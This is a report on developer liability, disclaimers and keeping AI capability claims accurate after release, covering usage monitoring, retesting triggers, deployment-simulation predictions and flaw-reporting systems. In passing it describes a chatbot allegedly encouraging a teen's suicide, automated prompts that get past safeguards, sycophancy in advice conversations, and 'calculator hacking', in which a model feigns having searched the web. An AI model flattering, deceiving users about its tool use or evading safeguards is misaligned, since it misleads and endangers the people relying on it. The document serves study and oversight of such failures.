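If the patient is harmed, liability law applies a different test from the AI Act. In negligence, a developer generally has to take reasonable care against harms it could have foreseen. Foreseeable uses and risks also matter in product liability, although American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

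Wang and colleagues set out the argument that developers of general-purpose models are protected from liability because many final uses are hard or impossible to foresee. Even if a developer can predict the general area of use, the model's complexity may make a particular outcome unforeseeable. Courts have long been reluctant to hold makers of general tools liable when those tools have many lawful uses. For example, telephone companies aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Similarly, a component's supplier is usually liable only if the component itself is defective or the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it into the larger product. Wang and colleagues add that this last rule is hard to apply to AI, because a model can't easily be separated from the changes someone made by fine-tuning it.

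They nevertheless reject the idea that developers should escape responsibility, mainly because developers keep control over the systems they release and have great power over the firms that depend on them. A more direct reply is that developers study how people use their chatbots and publish the results. Microsoft has sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Copilot by type of request, so it could hardly claim that medical questions were unexpected. A company that advertises its product for every part of life has also invited those uses. The telephone is a poor comparison because a chatbot composes advice instead of carrying it from one person to another.

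The two positions conflict in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, and that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and cited misuse, unforeseeable use and breaches of its terms. If the allegation about monitoring is right, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that this kind of use was unforeseeable.

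The reply works best for common uses. A developer can foresee that people will ask about chest pain, but perhaps not that a factory will use its chatbot to set the timing on a chemical process. The law generally requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, but not every detail of how it happens, so "wrong medical advice injures a patient" is probably specific enough. To win a negligence claim, the patient must also show that the developer took too little care and that this caused the injury. Ignoring usage data to avoid knowing too much would be a poor strategy for developers, because courts also ask what a reasonable company should have known.

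### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer can help define a product's purpose if everything else about the product is consistent with it. A chatbot that is sold only for drafting letters, refuses to answer questions about doses and states that it doesn't give medical advice has a fairly clear purpose. But the MHRA won't accept "this product is not for diagnosis" as proof that a product isn't a device if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on a website or in a sales presentation. Similarly, the FTC doesn't accept small print as a correction for a misleading headline in an advertisement.

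A disclaimer also doesn't replace safer design. MHRA calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and expects manufacturers to first address foreseeable misuse through design or other protections. The evidence that warnings do little to change people's behaviour supports that order.

A clear warning can reduce the damages in a lawsuit if it shows that the developer took some care or that the user ignored a known danger. It can also help the plaintiff, because a warning against relying on a chatbot for chest pain shows that the company foresaw people would do so. Terms of service may limit what a business customer can recover, but under the new EU directive a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

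## Correcting capability claims after release

Test results describe a tool as it was when tested. A claim based on them can become false within a month of release, even if nobody made a mistake. Developers therefore have to keep checking how a released tool behaves and tell people when an earlier result no longer holds.

### How an accurate claim becomes false

The most obvious reason to correct a capability claim is an update to the model. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's everyday model, with new versions of GPT-5.6. The update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), includes a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies about self-harm over a long conversation. The last version of the old model kept to OpenAI's policy in 96.7% of its replies, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in only 90.1%. OpenAI saw no such decline in live trials and said it would investigate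 the discrepancy. Sol also scored much higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on a test of help for clinicians, so a single update can leave earlier claims understating a model's performance in some areas and overstating it in others.

New tools can have the same effect. The assistant in the WildChat conversations couldn't open web pages, but many current chatbots can, so a help page that still lists this limit would be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, and added an appendix about them to a system card it had published 26 days earlier. Testing how Astra answers questions can't show what these agents will do while their users are asleep.

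Better prompts can overturn a claim about a product that hasn't changed. In one documented case, OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts to get past the safeguards of its earlier models, then ran these prompts on Astra and its predecessors. As OpenAI expected, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra. Any earlier claim about how reliably those two models refuse would have to take the new prompts into account.

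A new group of users may also need things that nobody tested, and results for an existing group can be published late. Teenagers had been using ChatGPT for years when OpenAI's August card became its first to include tests for users under 18, for whom stricter standards apply. On deliberately difficult conversations about eating disorders, the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant met those standards only 63.5% of the time.

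### The correction loop

To keep its claims accurate, a developer has to analyse how people use the tool, notice new or growing uses, test the tool on them, change the tool or its stated limits, and tell the people who rely on it. Anthropic's study of personal advice covers most of these steps.

A developer can analyse how people use a model without reading their chats. Anthropic's Clio tool gives employees no access to raw conversations and reports only patterns that cover a sufficiently varied group of users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used privacy-preserving analysis on a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in roughly 6% of these, someone asked what to do about something in their own life. One sample can reveal such a use, but a developer has to repeat the count with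 the same categories to find out whether it is growing.

Anthropic then used an automatic grader to test for sycophancy, and found it in 9% of the advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The company worked on relationship advice because it produced the most cases. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the advice conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, which they did most often about relationships.

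To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people push back. It then had the model continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

That comparison is hard to interpret. Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong makes the test harder for any model. But choosing conversations in which older models failed probably makes those models look worse than they usually are. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two versions, and acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training contributed. A new random sample would show whether the 25% had fallen for ordinary users.

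Notifying customers is the easiest step to neglect. Anthropic published its findings, but a firm that runs an advice service on Opus 4.6 needs to be told directly which version is affected, what the failure is and how often it occurs. If a fix will take time, the developer should update the model's stated limits first, since that is much faster than retraining.

### When to test again

A developer can decide in advance which events require a new test.

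| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or new standing instructions | Every context in the grid, starting with those where mistakes are serious |
| A new tool | Tasks that use it, and any stated limit it may remove |
| A new prompt that gets round a limit | The limit, with variations on the prompt |
| A use that passes a set share or number of conversations | That use, with fresh test items |
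| A new language, country or age group | Existing tasks, with people from that group |
| Several similar complaints | The failure, on a random sample as well as the reported cases |
| Six months without any of these | A small sample of everything |

The last row is included because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. When OpenAI researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the typical rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

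A buyer can't apply these triggers without knowing what has changed, and a model's name may not be enough to tell them. After the August update, people chatting with GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got the August version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work still ran the July one. A firm that used Codex and relied on the August results would have had results for a different version.

A dated change log helps readers track corrections. The one in GPT-6 Astra's system card has six entries from the first month. One corrects Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because OpenAI had run it with the wrong configuration. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so a buyer who hadn't kept a copy of them couldn't tell how much they had changed. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, because it keeps changing its tests, graders and policies, so buyers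 can't reliably measure progress by comparing successive cards.

Besides recording versions and dates, buyers should ask for notice of changes and keep their own test cases to rerun after each change. Fifty cases are enough to detect a severe drop in performance, but not a small one.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

Monitoring can also show whether the tests before release were any good. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks this. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tools, and the researchers use the rate of each kind as their prediction. After release, the same grader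 scores the new model's real replies to check the predictions. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and predicted rates for three releases, two of them in hindsight.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are four of the 20 predictions for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

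| Misbehaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

For harassment and emotional reliance, the simulation was less accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2. It beat that assumption in only 11 of all 20 categories, and on average it did no better. It was more useful for the changes a developer most needs to know about. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the assumption in 8.

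The simulation looks stronger when compared with OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the usual tests. But three of the usual tests' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed, so those tests couldn't predict a change.

The researchers' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. For GPT-5.2, they predicted that disallowed sexual content would become less common, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

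To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The rates in the rewritten replies should have matched the real ones, but they didn't for the worst categories, which means the simulated environment differed from the real product. Without that problem, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since replaced the software they think was mainly responsible, though imitating tools such as web search remains difficult.

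OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 before release, then revised them about six weeks later, after improving the simulation but before looking at the results. The revised predictions weren't always more accurate. In the model's system card, OpenAI had predicted that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised prediction was 37, which was further from the observed 63, although the system card's figure doesn't account for OpenAI's other safeguards. Publishing a specific prediction before release is good practice even when it turns out wrong, because it gives the developer something definite to correct.

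The predictions cover only part of what a buyer needs. The researchers left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The 20 categories are mostly about breaking rules and deceiving users, so they wouldn't show that a model had become worse at summarising leases. OpenAI considers the method suitable for predicting any property of a model in use, and a developer could try using it to predict how well a model does ordinary tasks.

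Outsiders can run a weaker version of this evaluation with public conversations. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the rest. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

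### Reporting flaws from outside

Developers' monitoring will miss some failures that outsiders notice. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a system for reporting such failures, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the system's three main parts.

A standard flaw report includes the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, it should also include how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. Developers need that figure to tell whether the problem is a one-off mistake or a reason to withdraw a claim.

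The second part is protection for researchers, because many companies' terms forbid the testing that finds flaws. Stanford HAI explains that the proposed "safe harbors" would protect good-faith testers from being sued or losing their accounts. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to every affected company. The same flaw often exists in several companies' models, and a downstream provider may not know that its supplier has received a report.

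Parts of the proposal now exist. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations adopting it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does. But adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, so a downstream provider can't use it to authorise testing of a model it buys from another firm.

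The standard report is now a working website, FLARE-AI, which accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any general-purpose system. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the person accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. Developers said they need these details to fix a flaw. FLARE-AI requires only six answers and shows further questions when they are relevant.

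The coordination centre is the least developed part. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to many recipients, but it was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. To reach any other organisation, the person reporting the flaw has to download the report and send it themselves, and nothing obliges the recipient to retest the model or correct a claim.

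### What 13 organisations publish

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviews what model providers tell the public about the effects of their models after release. It covers more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists the organisations, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI.

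The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing information about use. They had made moderate progress in supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback. The others had made only limited progress in reporting incidents. (The review rates their progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.)

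The public now knows more than ever about what people use AI for, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Providers also seek feedback on security risks more than on wider safety concerns. This makes capability claims harder to correct, because an error such as a wrong answer about a tenancy isn't a security flaw. However, the ratings measure progress in publishing, so a provider with a low rating may still monitor its models closely in private.

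### What monitoring misses

Conversation logs don't show what users do afterwards. In the 2024 trial of medical self-assessment, many people saw a relevant condition in the chat and then left it out of their answer. A developer looking only at the transcripts would have counted those conversations as successes. Similarly, Anthropic acknowledges in its study of personal advice that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. It suggests interviewing people afterwards, which would help, though people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't.

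The privacy precautions that make rare contexts hard to find also hide failures in them. Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more of these failures but make people easier to identify, so developers may have to recruit volunteers from small groups instead. Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's account of its own data. As a compromise, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR choose their own research questions and each study about 250,000 conversations through a privacy-preserving tool, then released the aggregate data.

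None of this works for an open-weight model that others run on their own computers, because the developer receives no logs, can't see new uses, and may have no way to contact the people who rely on an old claim. Partnership on AI found that practical difficulties with the existing guidance on open models reduce how much providers report. A hospital that runs such a model has the logs, so it has to do its own monitoring and check for corrections.
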